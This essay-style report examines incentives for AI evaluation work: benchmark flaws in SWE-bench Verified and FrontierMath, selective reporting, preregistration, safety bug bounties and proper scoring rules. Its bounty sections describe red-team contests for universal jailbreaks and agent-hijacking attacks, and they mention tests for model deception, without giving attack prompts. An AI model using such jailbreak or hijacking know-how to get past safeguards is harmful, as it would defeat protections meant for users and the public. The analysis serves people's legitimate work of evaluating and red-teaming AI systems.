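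Citation counts are probably worst at measuring how much an evaluation helped people make decisions. Regulators and release committees rarely write papers, so if Transluce's confidential findings led OpenAI's board committee to delay a model, Transluce might get no citations for it. Citations also take years to build up, while a release decision may take weeks. Nearly 40% of psychology papers get five or fewer citations in their first three years, so for many evaluations the count would be too low for anyone to tell good work from bad.

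Developers report scores on the benchmarks their rivals use, because customers want to compare models. A popular benchmark therefore attracts more users, and a better one has trouble replacing it.

### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before a human fixed it. Its solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model does not have access to. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then routinely reported scores on it when they released models.

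Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, looked for remaining errors for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They found 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved, examined 40 of them by hand and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed, which they considered relatively low.

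Eight months later, OpenAI found a much higher rate among the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that required one particular implementation. In one problem, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the task description left out. One problem described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.

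OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, or about 95 failures, many of which may have been caused by faulty tests.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human-written fix for some problems or their exact wording, so the models had evidently seen those problems in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI had a stake in the benchmark, which ranked its models against its competitors', but it had also helped create the dataset it was criticising.

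The tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review solutions that had passed, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although its *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives the old estimate of 5–10%.

### Corrections to FrontierMath

Epoch AI developed FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians and launched it in November 2024. Its original problems typically take specialists hours or days to solve, and OpenAI commissioned 300 of them. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20.

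That estimate was far too optimistic. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The hardest problems, which Epoch had added after the launch, had a slightly lower error rate than the rest (19 of 50, compared with 128 of 300), so adding them doesn't explain why the overall rate was higher than the early estimate.

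Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of models stayed much the same after the corrections, but scores rose across the board. The errors therefore did little harm to someone who only wanted to know which model was best at mathematics, but they misled anyone who wanted to know how good the models were. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about two-thirds. In other cases, corrections can change rankings. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) mentions an audit of tests in which models turn questions into database queries, where correcting the questions and reference answers could change which method came out ahead.

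Peer review doesn't reliably prevent weak measurement. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers, all from leading conferences, that introduced or substantially modified benchmarks for language models. They examined whether the benchmarks had construct validity, meaning that a score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. They narrowed down 46,114 papers by keyword and with an AI model, then had 29 experts assess those that remained.

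Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that their test measures what it is meant to measure. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell a real difference between models from chance. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". These percentages are approximate, because two experts assessing the same paper agreed only moderately well. They still show that an evaluator can publish at a top conference, and be cited for it, without showing that her test measures what she says it does.

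### Who gets credit for checking

The people who found these errors got little public credit. OpenAI's audit involved at least 828 reviews, but the report lists "OpenAI" as its only author and names none of the engineers. Epoch's announcement of the corrected FrontierMath doesn't name anyone who checked it. Without public credit, a young researcher has a harder time showing her next employer what she did, though the reviewers may have been content with wages. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, plus a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, which rewards careful work whatever the verdict.

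Brand and Denain got their names on a report by writing their own. Others publish the corrected benchmark under a new name, which people can cite. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives several examples, including MMLU-Redux, a revision of a widely used test of general knowledge. Publishing a new version works only for checkers who find many errors. Someone who spends months on a benchmark and finds it sound has no new version to release, although her result would be just as useful to the people who rely on it.

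Small repairs rarely justify a paper either. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) treats checking Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, as continuing maintenance. An audit produces a label for each defect, the evidence for it and, where possible, a proposed repair. The maintainers decide what to change. Software projects usually record who made each change. Benchmark owners could do the same, list those people as the new version's authors and ask users to cite it.

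Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want machine-learning conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, because the conferences have no robust process for correcting the errors they publish. The track would give critics a publication that hiring committees recognise, but also a reason to exaggerate what they find, so it would need reviewers who are as sceptical of the critique as of the original paper.

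### Ten tries at a useless test

Rewarding publication also encourages selective reporting, where evaluators publish or withhold results depending on how they came out. Suppose an evaluator's test for deception comes out positive 5% of the time whether or not a model is deceptive. She tries ten variants, changing the prompt or the scoring each time. If the variants are independent, the chance that none comes out positive is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so she has about a 40% chance of getting at least one positive result to publish.

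Suppose she publishes it and doesn't mention the other nine variants. Everything in her paper may be true, but readers who started with a 20% probability of deception and think the test catches 90% of deceptive models will raise that probability to 82%, when it should have stayed at 20%. If a hundred evaluators do the same, about 40 will publish a warning and the other 60 will publish nothing.

Real variants usually overlap, so the chance of a false alarm would be somewhat below 40%, though still above 5%. If she reported all ten, readers could adjust for them. For example, they could take a result seriously only if a useless variant would produce it at most 0.5% of the time, which would keep the overall chance of a false alarm under 5%.

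AI evaluators can vary many parts of a test, including the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and edit files. On SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. They could both have reported honestly, but someone who wanted to make the model look weak or strong could pick whichever figure suited them.

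Journals have long preferred new and positive findings. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a survey in which 54% of social science reviewers preferred studies with new findings, and another that found editors reluctant to publish negative results. For AI evaluations, the pressure can also go the other way, because a developer that controls publication would rather publish negative results, which report no problem with its system, than positive ones.

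### Committing before the results are known

An evaluator can register her plan before she starts, stating the claim, the variants she will run and how she will analyse them. Readers can then see whether anything is missing. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain all of this large drop.

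A public plan could tip off the developer, who might then train the model to pass. The evaluator can avoid this by depositing the plan under seal and publishing it with the results. The four claims Apollo Research has agreed to assess at OpenAI already work as a partial registration, because readers will notice if Apollo's reports leave one out.

Registration doesn't guarantee that anyone will publish a dull result. Some journals therefore offer registered reports, in which they review the plan and agree to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap could arise because researchers chose the format themselves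 and may use it for riskier ideas, but it is hard to believe that 96% of the hypotheses psychologists test are correct.

Registered reports may be the most useful of these remedies for AI, because the main danger is that someone blocks publication after seeing the result. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 allow this by requiring written approval of any publication. Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to a registered report, because Anthropic gave up its veto in advance.

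A third option is to collect forecasts before the results are known. If experts expected a large effect and the study finds none, the researchers can show that they learned something. In the trial of novices doing laboratory work, for example, forecasters had expected AI to help far more than it did.

It is less clear that forecasts help such results get published. *The Null Result Penalty* (Felix Chopra and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey experiment in which economists rated studies that found no effect as less publishable than equally precise studies that found one. The penalty was larger when experts had predicted a large effect. The paper presents this as a reason for journals to review studies before the results are known. Forecasts are still worth having as a record of what people believed, but on their own they probably won't do much to reduce selective reporting.

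### Credit awarded later

Much of the trouble with citations comes from rewarding work before anyone knows how good it is. In *Shoulda-Listened Futures* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson proposes that authors who feel neglected pay a small fee, which would be invested and used to have historians judge their work in a century or two. At a real return of 3% a year, $1 becomes about $19 in a century. If historians judged a random 1% of the works, a fee of $10 per work would give them about $20,000 for each work they judged.

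Hanson would have the historians redistribute a fixed total of attention among the works, so that they couldn't praise everyone. Each work's share would depend on how much attention it deserved for the sake of intellectual progress. Traders would bet on the verdicts now, and authors could use the market price to estimate their future standing.

The proposal suits AI evaluations better than the long delay suggests, because it often becomes clear within a few years whether a warning was justified. Over five years, 3% interest adds only 16% to the fees, so interest wouldn't pay for much. But if the organisers judged 1% of evaluations and spent $20,000 on each, they would need to charge only about $170 per submission, which is small next to what most evaluations cost.

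A reader of Hanson's post objected that historians will have biases too, because people whose ideas won gain status and later generations don't like to hear that the winners were wrong. The reader doubts that someone who opposed American independence would get a fairer hearing today than in the 1770s. But some biases fade, so posterity may still be fairer than an author's contemporaries. Hanson suggests a sensible test, in which several independent groups of historians judge papers from a century or two ago to see whether they agree. Agreement would show that the verdicts were consistent, though the groups could share a bias.

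Hindsight is a problem even for unbiased judges. If an evaluator correctly estimates a 10% chance of disaster, there will usually be no disaster. And if a developer fixes a problem because of a warning, nothing happens that would prove the warning correct. Judges should therefore ask how valuable the evaluation was given what people knew at the time, which is harder than checking what happened next.

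Retroactive funding is a more immediate version of the same idea. A funder promises to pay for work after seeing how useful it was. Optimism, a blockchain project, adopted this approach in 2021 for software that anyone can use for free. It argued that people agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. A retroactive funder could reward the reviewers who corrected FrontierMath, whose contribution is now easy to see but isn't reflected in any citation count.

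Cash flow is a problem because evaluators have to pay salaries while they wait for a prize. Suppose an evaluation costs $100,000 and has a one in four chance of winning a prize in three years. The prize would have to be $400,000 to cover the cost on average. If the evaluator borrows at 10% a year, it would have to be about $532,000, and more if she isn't sure that the funder will keep its promise. A well-funded organisation can take that risk, but a new one usually can't.

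Impact certificates, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014, are meant to solve this. The evaluator sells an investor a certificate that carries the credit for her work, including any later prize. She gets her $100,000 now, and the investor takes on the risk and the delay. Investors who are good at spotting valuable evaluations would make money, so they would have a reason to look for them.

But this only works if investors believe that someone will eventually pay. It also rewards gambling, because a certificate can't be worth less than nothing. For example, a report on a model's weaknesses might be equally likely to do $1 million of good, by getting them fixed, or $2 million of harm, by helping people exploit them. On average it does $500,000 of harm. But if the funder pays the full value of good outcomes and nothing for bad ones, the certificate is still worth $500,000 to an investor. The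 funder can remove this incentive by paying no more than the report's expected value when it was published, which in this case means paying nothing.

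## Bounties for reported flaws

A bounty pays only for flaws that meet the payer's published conditions. Software companies use bug bounties to hear about security holes before criminals exploit them. AI developers have been slower to offer them for safety flaws, such as a model giving dangerous advice. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it said model safety issues "do not fit well" in such a programme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, although Anthropic said it was already running an invitation-only programme. Both companies now offer safety bounties, but their terms are quite different.

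### From report to payment

The developer first states which products and kinds of flaw qualify and what testers may do. A tester who finds a flaw reports what it is, what harm it could do and how to reproduce it. The developer's staff then try to reproduce the flaw. If they succeed, they grade how serious it is and pay the tester accordingly. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd handle much of the administration.

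Grading flaws is harder in AI systems than in ordinary software because there is no agreed scale. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards) that help with cyberattacks. It scores how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond what existing tools offer, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0, however easy it is to use.

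Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The draft doesn't set payments for the levels, but if each were four times as serious as the last and level 1 earned $500, level 4 should earn $32,000. A developer that paid only twice as much for the worst flaws as for minor ones would encourage testers to look for the minor ones, which are usually easier to find.

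OpenAI's security bounty also pays extra for good reports. In November 2026 it raised its maximum payout to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, an exceptional flaw earns up to $100,000, which OpenAI multiplies by 1.30 if the feature is new and by 1.15 if the report is very good. A loyalty bonus for regular testers brings the total to $171,925. Before the change, one research team got only $5,000 for finding a way to read private chats.

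When two people report the same flaw, the first usually gets the whole reward. OpenAI has promised credit in its security programme only to the first person to report a unique flaw, and only if the report leads to a change in its code or configuration. Rewarding only the first report stops people from claiming someone else's discovery, but the second tester may have done just as much work.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

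In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty. It covers AI agents that outsiders can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to get around its account controls, such as by evading a ban. A hijacking attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they could lead directly to user harm and it could take specific steps to fix them.

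OpenAI says the programme rewards bug fixes, not requests for general improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. The rule is reasonable for a product team, but it excludes some of the most important findings. For example, evidence that a model tends to deceive its users might earn no bounty, because there may be no specific fix.

OpenAI's AI safety bug bounty pays a maximum reward of $7,500, and it paid two rewards averaging $500 in its first few days, according to Tom Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later reported only six rewards in total and an average of $250, the minimum, over the latest three months. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 flaws in its first three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety'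 Concerns*.

OpenAI pays much more in its private campaigns on biological risk. Participants look for a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of questions. In the campaign that opened in July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of its test questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. It repeated those terms for GPT-5 that September. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

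Anthropic's rewards have also grown. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only programme that lasted only days in May 2025 and offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards not yet released. The successor programme is open all year to accepted applicants and pays up to $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Testers get free use of a model. Anthropic pays more when the harmful answers are more detailed and accurate, and it decides at its sole discretion what qualifies.

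| Programme | Date | Top reward | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | August 2024 | $15,000 | Invited testers |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | May 2025 | $25,000 | Invited testers |
| OpenAI, biological risk | July 2025 | $25,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic, biological risk | March 2026 | $35,000 | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI, safety | March 2026 | $7,500 | The public |
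| OpenAI, biological risk | July 2026 | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |

Other developers offer less. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, compared seven developers and found that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for jailbreaks or similar flaws. Google paid for some kinds of attack on its models but excluded jailbreaks, and Meta paid only for privacy and security problems.

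### Paying only for positive results

A bounty would pay nothing for the 66% of novice test results that are negative, yet these results provide almost half of the test's expected information (0.123 of 0.253 bits). They also provide all of the test's value to a developer deciding whether to buy a $0.5 million safeguard, because only a negative result would change its decision.

Suppose the test costs an evaluator $10,000 to run. If the developer pays for every positive result, the bounty must be at least $29,400 for her to break even, since only 34% of tests come out positive. The developer would also be paying for false alarms, which make up 47% of those positives. Worse, the evaluator could collect the bounty every time by designing a test that every model fails.

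The developer therefore has to check reports and pay only for real flaws. Since only 18% of tests produce a true positive, the bounty must rise to about $55,600. The developer still pays an average of $10,000 per test, plus the cost of checking, but the evaluator no longer has a reason to produce false alarms that the check would catch.

The value of a check depends on how independent it is of the original test. If the developer reruns the novice test and its errors are independent of the first run's, a second positive raises the probability of a real flaw from 53% to 84%. But if the test gives false alarms because its scoring is wrong, the rerun will repeat them and the probability will stay at 53%. Requiring an attack to work half the time rules out flukes but not scoring errors.

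Checking also has to be strict enough to deter worthless reports. If one takes $50 of someone's time and has a 1% chance of winning $10,000, it is worth submitting. Larger rewards strengthen this incentive, which is one reason to reserve large prizes for accepted applicants. The problem of worthless reports also explains why OpenAI pays more for reports with a reliable demonstration, which engineers can check quickly.

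A fixed bounty becomes less attractive as models get safer. If only 2% of models gave novices material help, the evaluator would need about $556,000 per confirmed flaw to break even on the same $10,000 test. A developer that leaves its bounty unchanged will get fewer reports, both because there are fewer flaws and because fewer people think it's worth looking for them.

### Why reports don't measure how common flaws are

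A confirmed report proves that a flaw exists but is poor evidence of how common such flaws are, because testers report their successes and not their failures. A tester who succeeds on the first attempt can submit the same report as one who succeeds on the ten-thousandth. Comparing the number of reports on two models doesn't help much either, because the model with more reports may have more flaws or may have attracted more testers.

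Duplicate reports can help a developer estimate how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another independently finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so around five remain. This estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. Still, a developer that discourages duplicate reports by paying nothing for them loses the data it needs for the estimate.

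The developer would have to sample ordinary conversations to learn how often a flaw causes trouble in everyday use. A bounty is better suited to learning whether a determined person could break a safeguard at all. That may be the more important question for safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon, since one success could be enough to cause serious harm.

### When nobody claims the prize

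Suppose the audience thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a flaw that would win a bounty. Let d be the probability that someone would have claimed the prize by now if the flaw existed. If nobody has, the audience's probability should fall to

0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8].

If a system has a 20% chance of containing a flaw before a bounty opens, and d is the chance that someone would find and report that flaw if it existed, then an unclaimed prize lowers the chance of a flaw to about 2% when d is 90%, 11% when d is 50%, and 18% when d is 10%. An unclaimed prize is strong evidence of safety only if enough capable people looked for long enough and would have reported what they found. A small reward, a narrow scope and a reputation for rejecting valid reports all reduce d.

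Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten of the company's forbidden questions from a model with a prototype safeguard. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version.

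Anthropic put the new version online for a week in February 2025, and the public spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total, including prizes for two who did not meet the original conditions.

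The two tests aren't directly comparable. The safeguards and questions differed, and in the second test an automatic grader gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would get. But the second test suggests that 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak may be only weak evidence that none exists. If testers find one per 3,700 hours on average, and success is equally likely in any hour, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3000/3700), or about 44%. In that case d is only 56%, and an unclaimed prize should lower a 20% probability to about 10%.

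The six rewards from OpenAI's safety bounty are much harder to interpret, because we don't know how much effort people put into finding flaws. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says the most likely explanation for so few rewards is that the systems are robust, but suggests that too few people may know about the programme, or that OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI could help outsiders judge by publishing how many people took part, how long they spent and how many reports it rejected.

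Another problem with private programmes is that outsiders can't tell whether anyone has won a prize if winners can't speak about it. When OpenAI doubled its biological reward, its announcement didn't mention whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. A developer could also report selectively by announcing only the campaigns that nobody won.

### Arguments over safety bounties

*AI Safety Bounties*, a 2023 report by Patrick Levermore for the think tank Rethink Priorities, concluded that safety bounties were worth trying but would probably be less successful than bug bounties. Engineers can often patch a software bug and reward the finder, but a flaw in an AI model may not be fixed until the next version. As a result, testers get slower feedback and developers have less reason to pay.

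The closest precedent at the time was OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022, which drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. That is less than $7 per entry, but one researcher felt that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and would ask future entrants for several examples of the same problem, so the result doesn't show that bounties can't work.

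Levermore saw more promise in bounties as a way to discover talented testers, including people with no credentials. Companies paid about $57 per registered hacker on HackerOne in 2021, by his estimate, but fewer than 1% of accounts had ever won a cash prize. In HackerOne's surveys, users cared more about learning new skills than about money. So companies get a lot of free testing, but few independent evaluators could pay salaries out of bounties.

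One objection is that testers might discover dangerous methods and share or misuse them. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, replied that well-resourced criminals would look for them anyway, so it is better to help honest people find them first. This argument is good when the developer can fix the flaw quickly, but weaker otherwise. Levermore was unsure whether bounties would still do more good than harm as models became more dangerous.

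Another objection is that bounties turn public warnings into private reports. People were already posting jailbreaks on social media, and some of those posts had made policymakers take AI risk more seriously. Anthropic's current terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without its consent, so testers also give up public credit. Keeping a biological jailbreak secret is sensible while it still works, but that doesn't justify withholding the number of successful reports. Levermore recommended that organisers publish submissions by default and explain any exceptions.

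The developer also has a conflict of interest when it judges reports about its own product, because each valid report costs it money and may embarrass it. Levermore preferred an independent organisation that would define dangerous capabilities and offer up to $1 million for demonstrating one. He estimated that a trial would cost about $500,000 and take four months of staff time. Precise criteria should attract better testers, because testers can then predict what will earn a prize. But an independent programme needs a donor, and developers can more easily give testers deeper access to their models.

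Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, suggested a compromise. A tester would propose a flaw she thinks she can demonstrate, and the organiser would commit to a price before she starts. This would make unusual investigations less risky, although she would still earn nothing if she was wrong.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* makes the more specific criticism that OpenAI's 50% threshold is far too high. The arithmetic supports this, since an attack that hijacks only 10% of the agents that encounter it will still hijack about 100 out of 1,000. OpenAI's rules do make an exception for less reliable attacks with a high impact, if the tester can show that they aren't flukes. That partly answers the criticism, but the tester has to collect evidence without knowing how much will satisfy OpenAI.

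### Paying for the search

A similar scheme, ERROR, pays reviewers to find mistakes in scientific papers. A reviewer paid only for mistakes would earn nothing for checking a sound paper.

Combining a fee with a smaller bounty reduces the evaluator's risk, but it works only if the funder can verify the search, for example by inspecting her records. In the novice example, a fee of $8,000 and a bounty of $11,100 for each confirmed flaw would cover the $10,000 cost on average. But if nobody can see whether she ran the test, she could keep the fee and do nothing. Running the test would cost her $10,000 and earn her only $2,000 more on average, because only the bounty rewards effort that nobody can observe.

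Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled the choice between paying bounties and paying for vigilance. One way to reward vigilance is to pay the evaluator regardless of what she finds, but penalise her if a flaw she missed comes to light later. Suppose she receives a $12,000 fee and puts down a $120,000 deposit, and loses both if a missed flaw comes to light. Suppose 20% of models have the flaw, a careful search catches 90% of cases, and half of the missed flaws eventually come to light.

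A careful evaluator then has a 1% chance of losing the $132,000 deposit, so after paying for the test she makes $680 on average. An evaluator who skips the test and reports no problem has a 10% chance of losing it, so she loses $1,200 on average. Unlike a bounty, this arrangement pays evaluators who honestly report finding no problem. However, many small organisations couldn't afford the deposit, and someone independent would have to decide which missed flaws a careful evaluator should have caught.

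Penalties are also less effective when flaws are rare. If only 2% of models had the flaw, the careless evaluator would make $10,680 on average and the careful one only $1,868. The deposit would have to exceed $1 million to make the careful search worthwhile.

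## Scoring rules that pay for accurate reports

Bounties pay only for bad news. A funder who also wants to hear good news could pay for any result that changes the audience's beliefs, in either direction. But if pay depends only on how far beliefs move, an evaluator earns the most by exaggerating. In the novice test, the audience starts with a probability of 0.20 and an honest positive result moves it to 0.53, for a squared movement of 0.109. If the evaluator reports that the claim is certainly true, with or without running the test, and the audience believes her, the squared movement is 0.64, almost six times as much.

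In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, came close to this design when it offered prizes to people who changed its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes, put the chance of catastrophe from losing control of AI at 15%, assuming that someone builds AI able to replace human labour by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this probability to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

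Contestants had to persuade the fund's staff, so merely claiming to be certain would have won nothing. A panel of forecasters with strong records would also review some entries, in case the staff were too attached to their views. Even so, someone with good evidence that 15% was about right couldn't win the largest prizes. Beckstead acknowledged that the scheme might encourage people to disagree with the fund, and pointed to a separate $200,000 prize for a new standard reference on the question, which could be won without changing anyone's mind. After FTX went bankrupt, he wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor contest, with $225,000 for six essays that raised new considerations about AI.

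Both contests paid for influence on the funder's views, and neither waited to find out who was right.

### Why honesty pays under a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is a formula that sets an evaluator's pay based on the probability she reported for a claim and whether the claim turned out to be true. The rule is proper if she can expect to earn the most by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if any other report would lower her expected pay. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) says that meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s to reward honest forecasts.

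Let q be the probability the evaluator reports. The two best-known rules are:

- **Quadratic:** 1 − (1 − q)² if the claim is true, and 1 − q² if it is false.
- **Logarithmic:** log₂ q if the claim is true, and log₂(1 − q) if it is false.

Now let p be the probability she actually believes. Under the quadratic rule, she expects to score

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

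Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so she should report p. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is proportional to p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so her expected score is highest at q = p.

The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If an evaluator reports a probability of 0 for a claim that is true, she scores one point less than a perfect report under the quadratic rule and infinitely less under the logarithmic rule. A funder who uses the logarithmic rule therefore has to forbid reports of exactly 0 or 1.

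### Paying for improvement on the prior

An evaluator who repeats the audience's prior tells the audience nothing new, but she would still get a respectable quadratic score. The funder can fix this by paying her for the difference between her report's score and the prior's score, so that repeating the prior earns her nothing. The prior is fixed before she starts, so subtracting its score doesn't change which report is best for her.

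In the novice test, the logarithmic rule gives these improvements:

- +1.40 bits if the result is positive and the claim is true
- −0.77 if the result is positive and the claim is false
- −2.72 if the result is negative and the claim is true
- +0.28 if the result is negative and the claim is false

These outcomes have chances of 18%, 16%, 2% and 64%, so the average improvement is 0.253 bits, which is the uncertainty the test is expected to remove. With the quadratic rule, the average improvement is 0.056, which is the expected fall in variance.

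This scoring rule gives the evaluator no reason to withhold a positive result, whereas paying for the uncertainty each result removes does. After a positive result, she can expect to earn 0.383 bits by reporting it truthfully, compared with 0.187 bits after a negative result.

### What a $40,000 test would cost the evaluator

Suppose the test costs $40,000 to run. For the evaluator to break even on average, the funder must pay $40,000 / 0.253, or about $158,000 per bit. There is a 2% chance that the test comes out negative but the claim is true, in which case she owes the funder about $430,000 on top of the $40,000 she spent on the test. There is also a 16% chance of a false alarm, for which she owes $121,000. In the most likely case, a correct negative result, she receives $44,000 and makes a profit of $4,000.

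A small evaluator can't sensibly sign this contract. If she signs ten, there is an 18% chance that she has to pay the $430,000 at least once, even if she does everything right. An organisation as well funded as METR could survive that, but a group of three researchers probably couldn't. Someone who did sign might protect herself by reporting a probability closer to the prior than her true estimate, which reduces how much she can lose. The proof that honest reporting is her best strategy assumes she cares only about her average earnings.

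The losses grow if the funder can't settle every claim. If it can find out the truth about only a random quarter of them, it has to pay four times as much on those, which raises the worst possible loss to $1.7 million. Claims that nobody can ever settle need a different method.

Capping an evaluator's losses can destroy her incentive to report honestly. Suppose the funder keeps the price at $158,000 per bit but promises that the evaluator will never owe more than $100,000. If she runs the test and reports honestly, she makes about $10,000 on average after costs. If she runs the test and reports certainty whichever way it comes out, she makes about $40,000, because the cap limits her loss when she is wrong.

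If the funder promises that the evaluator will never owe anything, she won't run the test. She can simply report that the claim is certainly true. She has a 20% chance of being right, which is worth about $73,000 on average, while running the test and then exaggerating would earn her only $58,000 after costs.

*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) shows that if a funder adds up an evaluator's scores on several tasks and cuts off the total at zero and at the budget, the combined rule may not be proper, even if the rule for each task is. The funder can still choose the rules and cutoffs together so that honest reporting maximizes the evaluator's expected pay.

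The funder could instead add $430,000 to every payment. The evaluator would have no reason to lie, since the extra money doesn't depend on her report. But the funder would pay an average of $470,000 for a $40,000 test, and the evaluator could collect $430,000 by repeating the prior.

### The best bet for encouraging effort

Funders can do much better by choosing a scoring rule suited to the task. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) considers an evaluator who either does the work or doesn't, and a funder whose payments must stay between zero and some maximum. It looks for the proper rule under which doing the work raises the evaluator's expected pay the most. For a single claim, this rule is a simple bet on whether the probability is above or below the prior.

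In the novice example, the bet pays the evaluator $286,000 if she says "above 0.20" and the claim is true, and $71,000 if she says "below 0.20" and the claim is false. If she is wrong, she gets nothing. Without the test, she can expect $57,000 from either answer. With the test, she can expect $97,000, and the increase just covers the test's cost.

| Outcome | Chance | Logarithmic rule | Quadratic rule | Simple bet |
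|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result, claim true | 18% | +$222,000 | +$299,000 | +$286,000 |
| Positive result, claim false | 16% | −$121,000 | −$172,000 | nothing |
| Negative result, claim true | 2% | −$430,000 | −$215,000 | nothing |
| Negative result, claim false | 64% | +$44,000 | +$28,000 | +$71,000 |
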